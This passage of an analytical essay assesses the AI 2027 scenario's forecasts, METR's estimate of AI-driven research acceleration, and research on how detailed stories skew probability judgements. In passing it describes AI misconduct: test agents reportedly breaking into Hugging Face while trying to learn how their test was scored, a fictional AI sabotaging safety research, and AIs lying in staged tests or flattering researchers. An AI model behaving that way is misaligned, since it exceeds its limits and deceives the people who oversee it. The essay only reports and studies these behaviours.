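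4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

After 45 months the horizon is infinite, whatever it was at the start. The model also adds a speed-up from AI-assisted research, which brings dates forward. When somebody changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The result therefore depends heavily on the 10%, for which AI 2027 gave little justification and, at first, no range of uncertainty.

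The critic then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. A reader could not tell from the data which curve to believe, so the forecast depended on the authors' assumptions about how AI improves.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a more elaborate version of the model, which begins with the date when AIs match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Their write-up described fitting a curve to past scores, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. The critic called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in one of the write-up's tables. The published graph didn't come from either version. It showed one AI with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest AIs.

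Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published. He reran the simulations, agreed that the graph did not represent them, and released a new version with a range of uncertainty for the 10%. His forecast for a superhuman coder moved about two years later. He still disagreed with the critic about method, and the team argued that the assumptions about time horizons mattered less in the version it preferred. A year later, though, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", and gave two that the critic had already pointed out: nobody knows which horizon would be enough to automate coding, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the growth should be.

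The critique showed that the model gave little support for a date of 2027, but a poorly supported date can still turn out to be right.

### An outside tracker

One person with no connection to the authors has been following 53 predictions from AI 2027 and published a summary in April 2026. It lists 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind and 13 as "emerging". It is too early to test the remaining nine.

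The story's success rate depends on which labels count as success. It is 26% if only confirmed predictions count, and 51% if those ahead or on track count too. Leaving out the predictions labelled emerging or untestable raises the second figure to 87%, or 27 of 31. None of the six labels means "wrong", so a prediction that hasn't come true can be marked late but not failed.

According to the tracker, most predictions about AI abilities were running late, while those about security and government were coming true early. The main early example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own. In the story, an AI called Agent-2 has similar skills in early 2027, about a year later. Dealings between the US Defense Department and AI companies also resembled the story sooner than it predicted.

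This pattern depends on how one sorts the predictions. Finding software flaws is an ability, just like fixing bugs, and grouping it with the other abilities would weaken the contrast. Only four of the 53 predictions are labelled "behind", which is hard to reconcile with the statement that most predictions about abilities are late, unless there are very few such predictions or some of the late ones have another label.

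The tracker lists the evidence for and against each verdict, so others can challenge it. AI agents gathered that evidence, but one person chose the 53 predictions, interpreted them and approved every change of status. That person also used the authors' own grades as a reference point where possible, so the agreement between the two reviews is not independent confirmation. A better test would have several graders, including sceptics, assign verdicts separately and report how often they disagree.

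### Forecasts that lengthened, then shortened

The authors had pushed their dates back during 2025, but in 2026 they brought them forward again. Most of their forecasts that year concerned an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. These were the median dates:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
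|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the spring revision. The time horizons of new AIs had kept growing fast, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change was a judgement, and it accounts for about six months of the revision, since cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings of four months each.

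In August AI 2027 added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The method subtracts 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo started from a speed-up of 2 and assumed that the remainder doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for an automated coder is May 2028.

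The starting value for the AI speed-up was very uncertain. A METR study had found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average speed-up of 4, but they may have been too enthusiastic. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, starting from 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

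Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but anyone grading them must decide in advance which forecast to grade. Otherwise, Kokotajlo could take credit for the story's 2027 date if AI arrives then, or for his revised date of 2029 if it arrives later. Hardly any date would be a clear miss for Lifland, because his 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### METR's estimate

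The biggest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies let it use their models for free. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying data about released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

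The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year after that, 1.9 times as fast. METR's 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Other analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this share is very uncertain.

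Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published data are also weaker without Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace.

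For overall AI progress to double, researchers have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version.) AI progress comes from both computing power and better software, so if computing power grows at its old rate, software has to improve about two to three times as fast. Better software requires both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't rise, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of the software figure. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report 12 times.

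### A model that was too slow

METR's central estimate is that progress has sped up by 0.9 times the old pace. If AI causes 80% of that gain, it adds about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. From this figure, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

METR's figure of 1.7 is ahead of the 1.9 that AI 2027 has by the end of 2026 because METR measured all progress, while the 1.9 applies only to software. If software contributes a share s of progress, the overall pace is s × (software pace) + (1 − s). With s between a half and two-thirds, an overall pace of 1.7 means software is improving between 2 and 2.4 times as fast as before.

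The authors' own model had made this result unlikely. Its forecasts, published less than three months earlier, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. Under the usual 5% convention, this single observation is enough to reject the model.

The rejection is still not conclusive, because METR's figure is only an estimate of the speed-up. A noisy measurement can come out at 1.7 when the true value is lower, so under the model, the chance of a result like METR's was higher than 4%. If the estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies' models is closer to the truth, AI's contribution falls to about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster of AI progress, had expected for the year.

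The authors' model erred by predicting too small a speed-up, so its failure is evidence for rapid progress, not for the sceptics. If a faster model had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 40% chance, the observation would favour it over the authors' model by at least ten to one. A sceptic who thought AI would barely affect research gave the observation an even lower probability than the authors did.

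It also shows a weakness of grading by average pace, which can be a poor guide to later progress. In February the research speed-up had the lowest grade, and rescaling the story to 65% of its original pace would have delayed the predicted speed-up. By November, 19 months after publication, AI was speeding up research as much as the story predicted for month 24, a pace of about 126%.

To revise the model, Lifland and colleagues kept its structure, ran it with many different settings and used only the runs in which the speed-up matched METR's estimate for November. They now forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. The median date in the selected runs was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because that implied slower growth.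 Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

After weighing these results, all the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development considerably. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

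Filtering is reasonable if only the model's settings were wrong. If its structure is wrong, the surviving runs may match November by luck and be of little use for predicting 2027. An investigation into the cause of the error reached no firm conclusion. Several of the simpler methods avoid the old model but rely on data from Anthropic, so a flaw in that data could make them all wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He points out that when growth is accelerating, a small error in the rate can shift the date a long way.

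### Pace, politics and motives

To find out what these results mean for the story's ending, it helps to sort the graded claims by subject.

| Subject | Examples | Result so far | Could someone who rejects the ending expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | All 15 numeric predictions, coding agents, research speed-up | Mostly late in 2025, research speed-up early by November 2026 | Often, though not the recent speed-up |
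| Politics | Race between companies, military interest in AI | Closer race than in the story, military interest early | Yes |
| AI motives and takeover | Written rules for AIs, flattery, lies in tests, extreme incidents | One clear success, already true at publication | Yes |

The 2025 chapters make only a few claims about AIs' motives. Only the easy claim about written rules has clearly succeeded, and Grok's outbursts left the claim about extreme incidents unsettled. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not separately assess whether AIs would flatter researchers or lie in staged tests to get better ratings. Such an assessment would hardly have helped decide between the two sides, since people who reject the scenario's ending, such as Barnett and colleagues, can also explain flattery.

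Suppose believers in the ending gave each such claim a 95% chance of coming true and sceptics gave it 90%. Each claim that came true would then favour the believers by a likelihood ratio of 1.06. There have been fewer than ten independent successes, and even ten would favour the believers by only 1.7 to one.

The same problem affects many claims about pace. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, predicted among other things that AI still wouldn't come up with great business ideas or invent products that people want. An *AI 2027* co-author agreed with most of the list as a description of the median case. Another reader complained that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one in which life goes on fairly normally until early 2027 and one in which AI then suddenly takes over most office work, and that getting the first right doesn't show that the second will follow. The essayist who misread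 the 17% went further and argued that believers and sceptics would expect almost the same events until AI reaches human level. Lifland replied that there will be evidence before then, but that people will have to look for it carefully.

METR's estimate is probably the best example so far. Someone who rejected the ending because they thought AI could not speed up AI research much should now be less confident. Suppose they gave rapid self-improvement a 10% chance, and takeover a 10% chance if that happened, so the total chance was 1%. If METR's report raises the first figure to 50%, the total rises to 5%. The report gives no reason to change the second figure, because it measures how fast AIs improve, not their goals. Someone who rejected the ending because they expect AIs to stay under control can therefore accept the report's numbers and keep the second figure at 10%.

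METR treats the two questions separately. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

Observers have learned more about how AIs behave under pressure from events outside the story. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Believers can point out that the agents ignored the limits people had set for them, though sceptics can answer that they were trying to do well on a test, not to seize power. Cotra considers METR's report on research speed much more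 important evidence about AI risk than the attack.

AI 2027 makes more specific claims about motives later in the story. The clearest is that Agent-4 appears to sabotage safety research in September 2027. If researchers found a real case and could show that the AI was protecting its own goals, sceptics would find it hard to dismiss. If they found nothing, that would count less heavily against the scenario's authors, who never put much weight on details such as the AIs' goals (in the story, AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose). The authors have not said how likely they thought researchers were to catch an AI like Agent-4, so a grader could not work out how much a negative result should count against them.

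## What detail and storytelling do to judgement

Details can change how likely readers find a story's ending, even when its authors put little weight on those details. By the rules of probability, adding a detail can lower the chance that the whole story comes true but cannot raise it. Yet psychologists have found that added detail often makes a story seem more likely.

### Ten steps at 80%

"China steals a model and AI takes over" can't be more probable than "AI takes over", because it covers only some of the futures in which AI takes over. This is an instance of the conjunction rule, under which the probability that A and B both happen is never higher than the probability of B alone.

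A story quickly becomes less probable as steps are added. Suppose a story has ten steps, from automated coding to an AI takeover, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

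The 11% figure is the probability of one route to takeover, so if the figure for each step is right, the total risk is at least 11%. If AI still has a 20% chance of taking over in some other way when events depart from the story, the total is 10.7% + (89.3% × 20%), or about 29%. If that chance is 5%, the total is about 15%, and if it is 50%, the total is about 55%.

Multiplying the probabilities of all ten steps gives the risk of takeover only if a takeover needs every step. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model, but AI could take over without any theft. If a takeover needs only four of the steps, and those four are enough, the chance is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

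Optimists can point to multiple routes too, since an AI's plan to seize power could fail in many ways. So could a company's plan to keep its AI safe. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warned that people who judge by imagining scenarios tend to overrate a plan's chance of success when success needs a series of likely steps and failure can happen in many individually unlikely ways. Readers may therefore overrate the danger if they imagine the AI's plan, and underrate it if they imagine the company's.

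### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. Everyone chose from nine answers ranging from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more".

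The average answer was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.) The forecasters also gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a similar test, 245 students gave 2.2% to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California.

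In each case the extra detail supplies a cause. People can more easily judge how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are together. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the easier estimate and don't reduce it enough.

No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Some commentators argue that the second group was better informed, since the question reminded its members of a plausible crisis that the first group had overlooked. If so, 0.14% was too low and 0.47% may have been reasonable. The two averages are still inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth. Similarly, if someone gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance before reading a scenario and 5% afterwards, the change alone doesn't show whether they learned of a real danger or were swayed by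 a good story.

Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Many gave the second, smaller group the higher figure.

| How they put the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, after asking how many men were over 55 | 31% |
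| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after asking how many were over 55 | 11% |

Advanced students who had taken a statistics course made the error 28% of the time on the first version. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that several biases, including this one, disappear when people think in frequencies. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins sympathises with that approach but not with Gigerenzer's attempt to discredit the original findings. Even in the most helpful version of the heart attack question, one student in nine made the error. The error was harder to remove in other problems. Playing for $25, 65% of 125 students bet on a particular series of six die rolls, although they could have bet on just the last five rolls of that series.

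Readers of an AI scenario could use the same technique. They could imagine 100 possible futures, count those in which AI takes over, and then count how many of these resemble the story. That would keep the two numbers consistent, although both could still be wrong.

### Breaking an outcome into parts

Philip Tetlock reported a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When he asked experts about the futures of countries such as Canada, those who broke a broad outcome into specific scenarios tended to judge it more likely. They did this for competing outcomes too, so their probabilities could add up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were more prone to this because they could imagine more ways for each outcome to happen. In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues trained some participants to build scenarios and warned them against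 this mistake and against predicting too much change.

Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe 5%, then lists the ways it could happen and gives 4% to a takeover, 4% to an engineered pandemic, 3% to a war that AI starts and 1% to everything else, for a total of 12%. If they also list the ways to avoid catastrophe, they might give 35% to AI progress stalling, 45% to developers making AI safe and 30% to governments restricting it in time, for a total of 110%. The two lists add up to 122%. Scaling them down to 100% puts catastrophe at about 10%. That is still higher than the original 5%, which is reasonable if the list contains dangers the person had forgotten.

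Breaking a chain into smaller steps has the opposite effect, lowering the overall estimate. If a step with an 80% chance consists of four smaller steps, each of those should have a chance of about 95%. People who are reluctant to sound so sure may give each one 80%, which reduces the chance of the original step to 41%. An advocate can therefore make catastrophe look more likely by listing many ways it could happen, or less likely by listing many steps it would need.

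### Stories, statistics and memory

Research on persuasion, most of it about subjects other than AI, doesn't show that stories always work better than numbers. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined 37 studies of beliefs with 7,376 participants and found a modest correlation of 0.17 between encountering a story and believing what it implied, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that in health campaigns, statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories changed intentions more. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories raised people's sense of risk and intention to act.

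Emotion may explain part of the disagreement. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low. An AI catastrophe would be both severe and personal, so a story should persuade readers who take the danger seriously better than statistics would. Readers who think the danger sounds like science fiction may not be engaged enough for a story to have that effect.

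People also remember stories longer than statistics. In an experiment reported in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), a statistic about a product initially changed people's estimates by about 20 percentage points, and a story changed them by about 18. Within a day, the effect of the statistic had faded by 73% and that of the story by only 32%. A reader may therefore remember how AI took over in a scenario long after forgetting how probable its authors said it was.

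Some participants in online debates about *AI 2027* think most people can't make sense of a bare 10%. They say people hear it as "no" because 10% is small, or as "certain" because the disaster is terrible and someone credible considers it possible. This is an impression, not an experimental result. Kahneman and Tversky similarly observed that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight, but 10% is not that unlikely. Better evidence that people struggle with such numbers comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which got much lower estimates of extinction risk from the public when it asked for odds instead of percentages.

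One suggestion is to avoid percentages and tell policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out very powerful AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Listeners who hear both an early date and a likely one are less likely to mistake either for the whole forecast. This works less well for a catastrophe the forecaster doesn't expect, because there is no likely date to give.

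### Experiments on warnings about AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on readers of *AI 2027*. The closest study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), surveyed 111 AI experts. Each expert rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. One passage came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid scenario of the near future, and another from a WIRED article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the reading had any effect, and experts responded to these two passages in much the same way.

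Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, Field had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations between two passages, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) That is a large difference for a few minutes' reading, so the survey can't rule out a moderate effect. AI experts may also be harder to sway than the public.

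*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. Participants who read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity rated its ability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who read no headlines. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. Both groups still considered immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses more likely. However, participants read headlines rather than scenarios, and believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is different from expecting one.

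Two studies in 2026 found larger changes, but neither had a control group. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people excerpts from three articles on the dangers of AI. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but the results for their views on whether people might lose control of AI were inconclusive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation, where the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds less. This audience had chosen to attend and began with a median estimate of 50%, so other audiences might respond differently.

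*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study aimed at building public support for AI regulation, found that existential risk was the weakest theme. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which was most compelling and which least. Messages about jobs and children did best. The method ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show that the ones about existential risk had no effect. Telling a story didn't guarantee a high ranking, since one of the weaker messages was a short story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

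Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to most people, who underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up. They didn't test this. If they are right, readers find it hardest to believe the most important part of the story, in which AI speeds up its own development.

Making a danger feel closer may not change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI about their own lives after a policy failure. One experiment (1,007 people) was about cuts to science funding, and another (894 people) was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same topic, writing a personal one made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but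 only 0.16 for science funding. The gain for science funding was even smaller, and not statistically significant, when compared with writing about an unrelated subject.

An early date may not raise much alarm either. In a March 2024 survey experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people told that AI breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people given distant dates. The experiment was about jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about catastrophe.

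*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment on how an AI scenario affects probability estimates. The 42 participants came from a LessWrong channel on Telegram. About half were asked to imagine being the US president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough in AI, and all of them estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The scenario may have raised the estimates, but the group was too small for a firm conclusion.

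To test how a story like *AI 2027* affects people's judgement, researchers could randomly assign them to read the scenario, a plain list of its main forecasts, or an unrelated text. They could then ask everyone to estimate the chance of catastrophe by a fixed date, and ask again a month later. Comparing the scenario group with the list group would separate the effect of the storytelling from that of the information.

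### Checkable detail and vivid detail

A detail can make a forecast easier to check, more vivid or both. Readers can compare a predicted benchmark score and month with what happens, while a description of an anxious meeting at an AI company is easy to picture but gives them little to check. Adding either kind of detail makes the full story less probable, but can make it feel more probable if the detail seems to explain what follows.

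Tversky and Kahneman made a similar point about lawyers who fill gaps in a case with guesses about motive. The guesses make the case more coherent and can make it more convincing, but they can only lower the probability that the whole account is true. Tversky and Kahneman still saw value in detail, noting that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, and that a forecast has to risk being wrong to be informative. "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%" can be more useful than "between 3% and 12%", even though it is more likely to be wrong.

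Authors can keep much of the benefit of checkable detail by publishing a scenario's main claims separately, each with its probability if the earlier ones come true. They can also give the probability of the ending by any route, so that readers can see that an author gives the full story a 1% chance, for example, but a takeover 30%. *AI 2027* has separate forecasts for some of its claims, but most readers will remember the story.

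A vivid story can still be useful for planning. A government official who reads one about a stolen AI model may notice that nobody has decided who would respond. That is worth knowing even if the theft has only a 5% chance of happening. The official makes a mistake only if they treat how real the story feels as evidence that the theft is likely.

### A year in the title

Some readers who share the concerns behind *AI 2027* worry that if 2027 passes without superhuman AI, the public will dismiss the warning altogether. One argued that a date between 2028 and 2030 would have kept the story relevant for longer. Another expected people either to forget the story by 2028 or to cite it as a reason to ignore other warnings, including ones its authors consider more likely to come true.

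How much a missed date should lower readers' trust depends on what they thought the title meant. Readers who, like Alexander, saw the story as a fast scenario with a one-in-five chance should lose little trust. But suppose a reader took the title to mean a 90% chance, which nobody forecast, and a rival forecaster gave 1%. If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.10. A reader who began by trusting both equally would then correctly conclude that the 90% forecast had only a 9% chance of being the better one.

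One of Kokotajlo's co-authors replied that choosing the most likely year is fine if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about what it means. He said the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view because letting one person decide seemed better than writing by committee, and the others found 2027 plausible enough to help. He also saw some value in telling people that things could change drastically very soon. But he conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own forecast and Kokotajlo's.

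Others defend the early date by arguing that people should hear about a serious danger even if it is less than 50% likely to arrive that soon. That is a good reason to publish a fast scenario, just as engineers plan for a flood worse than the one they expect, but a weaker reason to put the year in the title without saying how likely it is. A later year would have protected its authors' reputation for longer, but the scenario would have taken longer to check against events, and that check is what makes a dated scenario worth writing.

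It is unclear whether a missed date would discredit the warning. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found in *Learning From False Stories* that false stories continued to influence people's beliefs after correction, while false numbers had little or no effect. Their experiments were not about forecasts, and a prediction that fails is different from a report that was never true. By analogy, though, readers might reject the year 2027 and still find an AI takeover easy to imagine. The scenario's writers have moved their forecasts back towards 2027 since METR's report, so they may not miss it by much.

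## Whether accuracy on near-term questions carries over to catastrophe

Readers who would dismiss the danger of AI because a scenario got its date wrong are using a forecaster's answer to one question to judge their answer to another. Forecasting researchers do this more systematically. Because they can't usefully score a single 10% forecast of catastrophe, they score the people who make such forecasts on questions that resolve within a few years, then check whether the most accurate people see more or less danger than the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on ordinary questions is any evidence of accuracy about human extinction. Researchers can partly test whether that doubt is justified, and the most direct evidence comes from a tournament in 2022.

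### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before ChatGPT was released. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or threats to humanity in general. They made their own forecasts, then revised them while arguing in teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions up to 2030, used reciprocal scoring for later dates, and gave prizes for good written explanations.

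The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Extinction here included any fall in the population below 5,000 people.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Participants also recalled some careless answers, such as giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

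Neither side persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if people were methodically weighing faint clues about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when a wrong answer would not soon embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other people's estimates of long-term risk.

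Discussion did bring some people closer to others in their own group. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two people could account for much of the increase.

The participants most and least worried about AI also agreed surprisingly closely on 45 short-range questions. This makes it hard to settle their dispute with near-term scores, because two people who give the same answers get the same score, whatever they believe about 2100.

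### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The organisers compare the groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. On all four resolved questions about AI benchmarks, AI did better than most participants had expected. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

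| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to one in the experts' favour. But all four depended on the same advances in language models. Counting them as a single result, with the geometric mean of the four ratios, reduces this to 2.8 to one.

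The experts had no such lead across all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only in AI, where change was fast. Their better results on AI may partly reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

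Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A good score on such questions shows that a forecaster expected things to carry on as usual, which is little help in deciding whom to trust about an unusual event.

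The organisers then compared each participant's accuracy with that person's estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

That doesn't prove that near-term skill is irrelevant to catastrophe, because luck has a large effect on a score from 38 questions and weakens any correlation. Suppose the true correlation between skill and estimated risk is 0.3, but three-quarters of the variation in people's scores is luck. The expected correlation is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which is about the smallest that would be statistically significant even if all 169 participants answered every question. So a modest relationship could exist without being detected. For now, though, the tournament's accuracy scores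 are no reason to believe either 3% or 0.38%.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

### A panel that keeps answering

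In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month and which is due to run for three years. *Introducing LEAP* lists more than 300 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Repeated questions about the near future should eventually give each panellist a much longer record than the tournament did.

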